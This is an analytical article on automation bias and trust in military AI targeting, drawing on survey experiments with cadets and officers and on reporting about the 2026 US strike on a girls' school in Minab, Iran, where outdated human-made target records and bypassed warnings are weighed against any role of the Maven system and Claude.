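| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| The highest number of civilian deaths, instead of none to two | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy, instead of some human control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection, instead of strikes | +0.07 |
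| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, a little more than one step on the five-point scale. This agrees with the Israeli finding that people are most wary of AI when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space made little difference, and neither did which other countries had adopted it.

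The officers' average trust scores look more like conditional acceptance than the scepticism Lushenko emphasises. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and for technology with only moderate precision. It fell to 0.47 when the number of civilian deaths was highest.

The scenarios told respondents how precise the technology was and how many civilians it had killed. An officer reviewing a real target may learn these facts late or never. One respondent wanted precision above 95 percent for strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. At work, the same person might accept a less accurate system if headquarters had already approved it, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender at 90 percent accuracy. Several scenarios also involved technology that acts on its own, so the ratings are only partly about decision aids.

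*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers, took the survey in November 2023. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with AI, including less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. These cadets and those at West Point belong to roughly the same generation, so youth alone is unlikely to make officers discerning about AI.

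### Whether knowing about AI helps

If education made the West Point cadets better at resisting wrong advice, armies could teach the same skill to others. The wider survey from which the 702 civilians came, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), partly supports this idea. It gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and measured their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the least background were slightly averse to AI, those with a little were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

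Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, so their survey can't show how a course changes one person. If individuals followed the same pattern as they learned, a short course such as the six-hour Maven course for operators could conceivably turn a soldier who avoids AI into one who relies on it too much. Only 25 of the 9,000 people in their sample (0.3 percent) answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 West Point cadets (14 percent). Most of those at the top of the survey's scale must therefore have got there through familiarity and experience rather than knowledge.

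The West Point comparison gives less support to AI education than its conclusions suggest. On a scale from zero to one, the cadets' average score for AI background was 0.41 and the civilians' was 0.25. But in the regression, being a West Point cadet predicted whether a person followed wrong advice, while the AI background score did not. The cadets may have benefited from something the score did not measure, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, or they may have taken the task more seriously. The two groups together made at most 163 such errors, so the regression could also have missed a modest effect of AI background.

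The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence. The researchers compared two existing groups and did not train either one. To test whether a course works, they would have to randomly assign some cadets to it and compare their errors with those of cadets who had not yet taken it. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggested training could reduce automation bias, but said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

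### A few trials and months of work

Each West Point cadet received only about four or five recommendations from the AI, too few for a habit to form, and roughly half were wrong. A Maven analyst may see hundreds in a week, most of them right if the software is good, and may come to check them less, as officers reportedly did with Lavender. The West Point and Australian experiments could not reproduce that change because they didn't give participants a long run of good advice before the first serious mistake.

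Nothing serious depended on the participants' answers. West Point offered a small course bonus for completing the survey, whether or not the answers were right. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, as the responses about civilian casualties suggest. They might also make the officer more willing to accept the software's answer, for fear of delaying a strike that could protect friendly troops.

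A demand for targets could have a larger effect than habit or stakes. Suppose an officer must forward 50 targets by evening and the software has suggested 60. The officer can reject only ten, so if 20 look doubtful, at least ten doubtful targets will go forward, however little the officer trusts the software. Cadets who rejected the AI's advice about an aircraft had no quota to meet and did not have to answer to a superior.

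Kahn and colleagues suggest using teams in a laboratory to test the effect of procedures that tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They also suggest repeating their experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

An army could also run a longer test in its own exercises. If 40 analysts each reviewed 100 suggestions a day for 20 days, and the organisers made 2 percent of the suggestions wrong, the analysts would face 1,600 errors in total during ordinary work. If half the analysts had a daily quota and the other half had none, the organisers could see whether analysts caught fewer errors in the fourth week than in the first, and how much of any decline came from the quota.

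## Warnings and checks in the 2026 Iran campaign

Officers in a real campaign have quotas and superiors, which the experiments left out. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American staffs were preparing strikes with the Maven Smart System, and Pentagon leaders wanted targets quickly. On the first day, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. If the pace of war overrides the caution that people showed in experiments, the effect would likely appear in a case like this. Commanders reportedly skipped a check because they were in a hurry, but the check was on an old record that humans had made, and nobody has shown publicly that AI recommended the building.

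### A thousand targets in a day

In late 2024 the military combined Maven with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders could then ask the software for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the software could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

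The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) reports that Israel took on the job of killing Iran's leaders and used its own AI platform.

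The public accounts don't give the number of reviewers in Iran or the time they took, so we can't compare their review time with the 20 seconds reported from Gaza. A thousand suggestions in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each depends on how many people shared the work. Fifty officers working around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on every target.

It is also unclear what the software did when it "suggested" a target. It might have found a missile launcher in that morning's satellite images, or it might have moved an entry up a list that humans had compiled years before. According to a letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026), the opening strikes relied on preselected lists, so the second is quite possible for those strikes.

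Former military leaders described how such lists work in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Analysts choose a "deliberate target", such as a naval base, well in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The target goes on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers check it again. They were describing normal practice, not what they had seen happen with Minab.

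Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said that humans always make the final decision. The reports about Minab are consistent with that, since humans approved the strike, using information about ten years out of date.

### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 showed the future school inside the compound of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name that served children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard.

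The American record still listed the building as military. People familiar with the strike described it differently to the Washington Post, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran. One said that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but was not sure whether officials had mistaken the school for the depot or the missile had hit the wrong place.

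On the morning of 28 February, US forces were attacking the base next to the school. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles struck the school compound in quick succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Parents were hurrying to the school to take their children home because the war had begun a few hours earlier.

Counts of the dead differ. The Washington Post cited Iranian state media for a total of at least 175. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) also cited state media, but for at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had died (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). The research group Airwars has since identified 157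 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Airwars has identified 45 fewer children but 20 more adults than the 168 and 14 that state media reported, so victims it has yet to trace can't explain the whole difference.

### The note that commanders never saw

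By 11 March, a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated information, which Kaine wrote in his letter came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

The agency runs the main target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. After that, nobody may look at the entry again until someone considers a strike.

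In June, Bloomberg reported that an analyst had flagged changes at the Minab site in 2019 (the Los Angeles Times also ran the article, and The Decoder summarises it). The analyst had used a digital tool that was not linked to the target database, and the information never reached commanders. Presumably someone would have had to enter the finding again in the database. This need for double entry may have left a school on a target list. It also led the tanker planners in Qatar to treat their official software as paperwork.

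Commanders never saw the note, so this part of the case was neither disuse nor over-reliance. One of CNN's sources similarly said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at Minab but that the findings never reached the database. The two reports may describe the same event; if not, the military missed two chances to correct the record.

Reviewers also missed the change. According to Bloomberg, they looked at the building several times without anyone updating the database. The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, but that doesn't fully explain the mistake. Those images would date from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared and around the time the analyst noticed the changes. Looking more closely might therefore have helped the reviewers more than having newer images.

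In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a blogger writing as dolos suggests that the military probably gave the whole base a single identification number, with separate aim points for individual buildings, and that planners then kept the base in a contingency plan for war with Iran. This is conjecture, but it would explain why repeated reviews didn't help. A reviewer who asked whether the base was still in use would have correctly answered yes without asking about each building.

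The reviewers apparently trusted the entry and approved the target without an independent check, much as people do when they over-rely on AI. But the entry came from human analysts, and its official status may be why the reviewers trusted it. An officer who would have questioned a new detection from Maven might not have doubted a site that colleagues had approved several times.

### Warnings that commanders did see

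On 7 July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Three sources said the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The commanders ignored them for "expediency".

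According to Yuan's (2026) account of the CNN report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Both MIDB and MARS indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Analysts didn't have time to update everything, so they began with "high-level" targets, meaning missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces. When the war started, many "low-level" targets, including the site at Minab, still had old information.

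Updating the launchers first was reasonable, since mobile launchers can kill American troops and their old positions are useless. A building's coordinates remain correct for decades, even as its use changes. It is harder to see why commanders struck the low-level targets before anyone had checked them. If a site was unimportant enough to check last, the strike on it could probably have waited too. Commanders may have wanted to hit the base before its crews dispersed, but they could still have struck the rest of it and left the doubtful building for later.

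The commanders' decision was disuse by the definition used for older automation, because they ignored an automatic warning that would have helped. The warning was much simpler than anything Maven does, perhaps just a rule that marks a record when its last review is too old. But CNN does not report any source saying that the commanders doubted the warning. They apparently accepted that the information was old and went ahead, unlike the Stark's operator, who muted an alarm that went off too easily. They resemble the F-35 commander who made maintainers correct bad data in peacetime but expected to fly with it in a war.

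The warnings may still have suffered from the base-rate problem. If nearly every Iranian record carried one, commanders could learn little from the warnings about which sites had changed. Suppose the databases flagged 2,000 sites and two had become schools or clinics. Each warning would have a 0.1 percent chance of marking one of those two, and a busy officer could easily dismiss it. But at an hour per site, a hundred analysts could check all 2,000 in two ten-hour days. That is 1,000 hours of work for each mistaken strike prevented, or fewer than seven hours for each life saved if the strike would have killed as many people as Airwars has named. Leaving the flagged sites off the first day's list would have taken no analyst time.

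These commanders did not show the caution found in the experiments, where Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow AI when the scenario showed that a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The Minab record described a military building, so a commander who would have refused to hit a school had no obvious reason to hesitate. The only warning sign in front of the commanders was the age of the information, which is much less alarming than an estimate of 150 dead children.

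Pressure from above apparently overrode a known rule about checking data. This is some evidence that the pace of war can lead people to neglect precautions, but it doesn't show that officers under pressure defer to AI.

### Whether AI was to blame

The chronology supports people who blame humans. The building had become a school by 2016, the year before Project Maven began, so the entry describing it as military must have been older than the project. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Similar errors happened long before current AI systems. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had picked the wrong building and the databases used to check it lacked the embassy's correct location.

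Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told Bloomberg that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a neglected career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. Even in 2017, he could barely find people to do the work. A shortage of targeting specialists would leave fewer people able to notice that a naval building now had a playground.

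Some who hold this view think more AI might have prevented the strike. Software could compare the target list with public maps and flag anything odd for a human to check, such as a school's name at a military address. Semafor reports that if the final reviewers had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have sent the target for further analysis by computer vision. An automatic comparison would not need a human to notice the problem first, but it would produce another warning, and commanders had already bypassed the warnings they had. The new warning would help most if it identified a specific problem, such as that the building was now a school, or if the system blocked the strike until someone had checked.

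The opposing view is that AI sped up the war so much that checking could not keep pace. Prospect connects questions about Minab with Maven's role in producing targets during the first 24 hours. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) calls the strike an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The argument could hold even if AI did not misidentify the school. If software lets a headquarters find, rank and assign weapons to 1,000 targets in a day, leaders will come to expect that many. Checking whether a building is still a barracks takes as long as before, so staff cut the checks to meet the demand.

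CNN's account supports the last step of this argument, since people did cut checks to produce targets faster, but it doesn't establish the earlier steps. Pentagon leaders may have demanded more because they knew what Maven could do, or they may have wanted a large opening attack anyway, as commanders did long before AI. Analysts could also have used any time Maven saved them to check the old records, in which case the fault lay with whoever told them to use it for other things.

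Staff cuts may have weakened the checks too. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), American forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources, consulting teams that advised on civilians near a target, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. But the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). In the Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026), a former official says the military knew its no-strike lists, which record places to avoid, were out of date, and that work on updating them had stopped. Central Command disputed part of the agency's reporting on staffing. If the cuts did weaken the checks, they support the view that an organisation's choices determine how well people check, whatever software they use.

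AI's part in the strike is still unclear, partly because Maven both provides AI tools and stores data. The former defence official quoted by Reader Supported News said that agencies build their target databases on it. One person could therefore have entered the Minab site in Maven, and another approved it there, without any AI model assessing the building. Alternatively, Claude may have ranked the base highly enough to put it among the first day's strikes. In that case, a human would have made the original mistake and AI would have helped turn it into an attack. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting by The New York Times that the attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered version of Maven.

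There is also no public account of whether the AI's target ranking factored in the age of each record. If it did not, an officer could have seen a ten-year-old entry beside a launcher found that morning, with nothing in the ranking to distinguish them. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this check before the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If staff did carry it out, the school stayed on the target list despite a check designed to catch this kind of error, and haste is a less complete explanation.

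For now, human error better explains how the school got on the list and stayed there for ten years, since nobody was in a hurry for most of that time. Haste better explains why commanders didn't have the entry checked in early 2026, when they had been told it might be wrong. AI may have added to that haste, but the public evidence for this is weak.

### An inquiry that few officers could read

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the missile hit the intended target and what it damaged. Analysts finished both within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider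 mission. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered this third stage, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the Pentagon intended its separate inquiry to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run together. The first source said both could have gone ahead at once.

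That inquiry, under a general from outside Central Command, produced an initial report in April, which Central Command then kept. The US official said the delay was for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In June some senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July. Trump told Fox News that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Five months after the strike, according to Airwars, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released any findings.

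The secrecy also affected the people choosing targets. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings. As a result, most of the officers still launching strikes against Iran could not use them to avoid a similar mistake. The error itself was widely known, unlike those that reportedly went undiscovered in Gaza.
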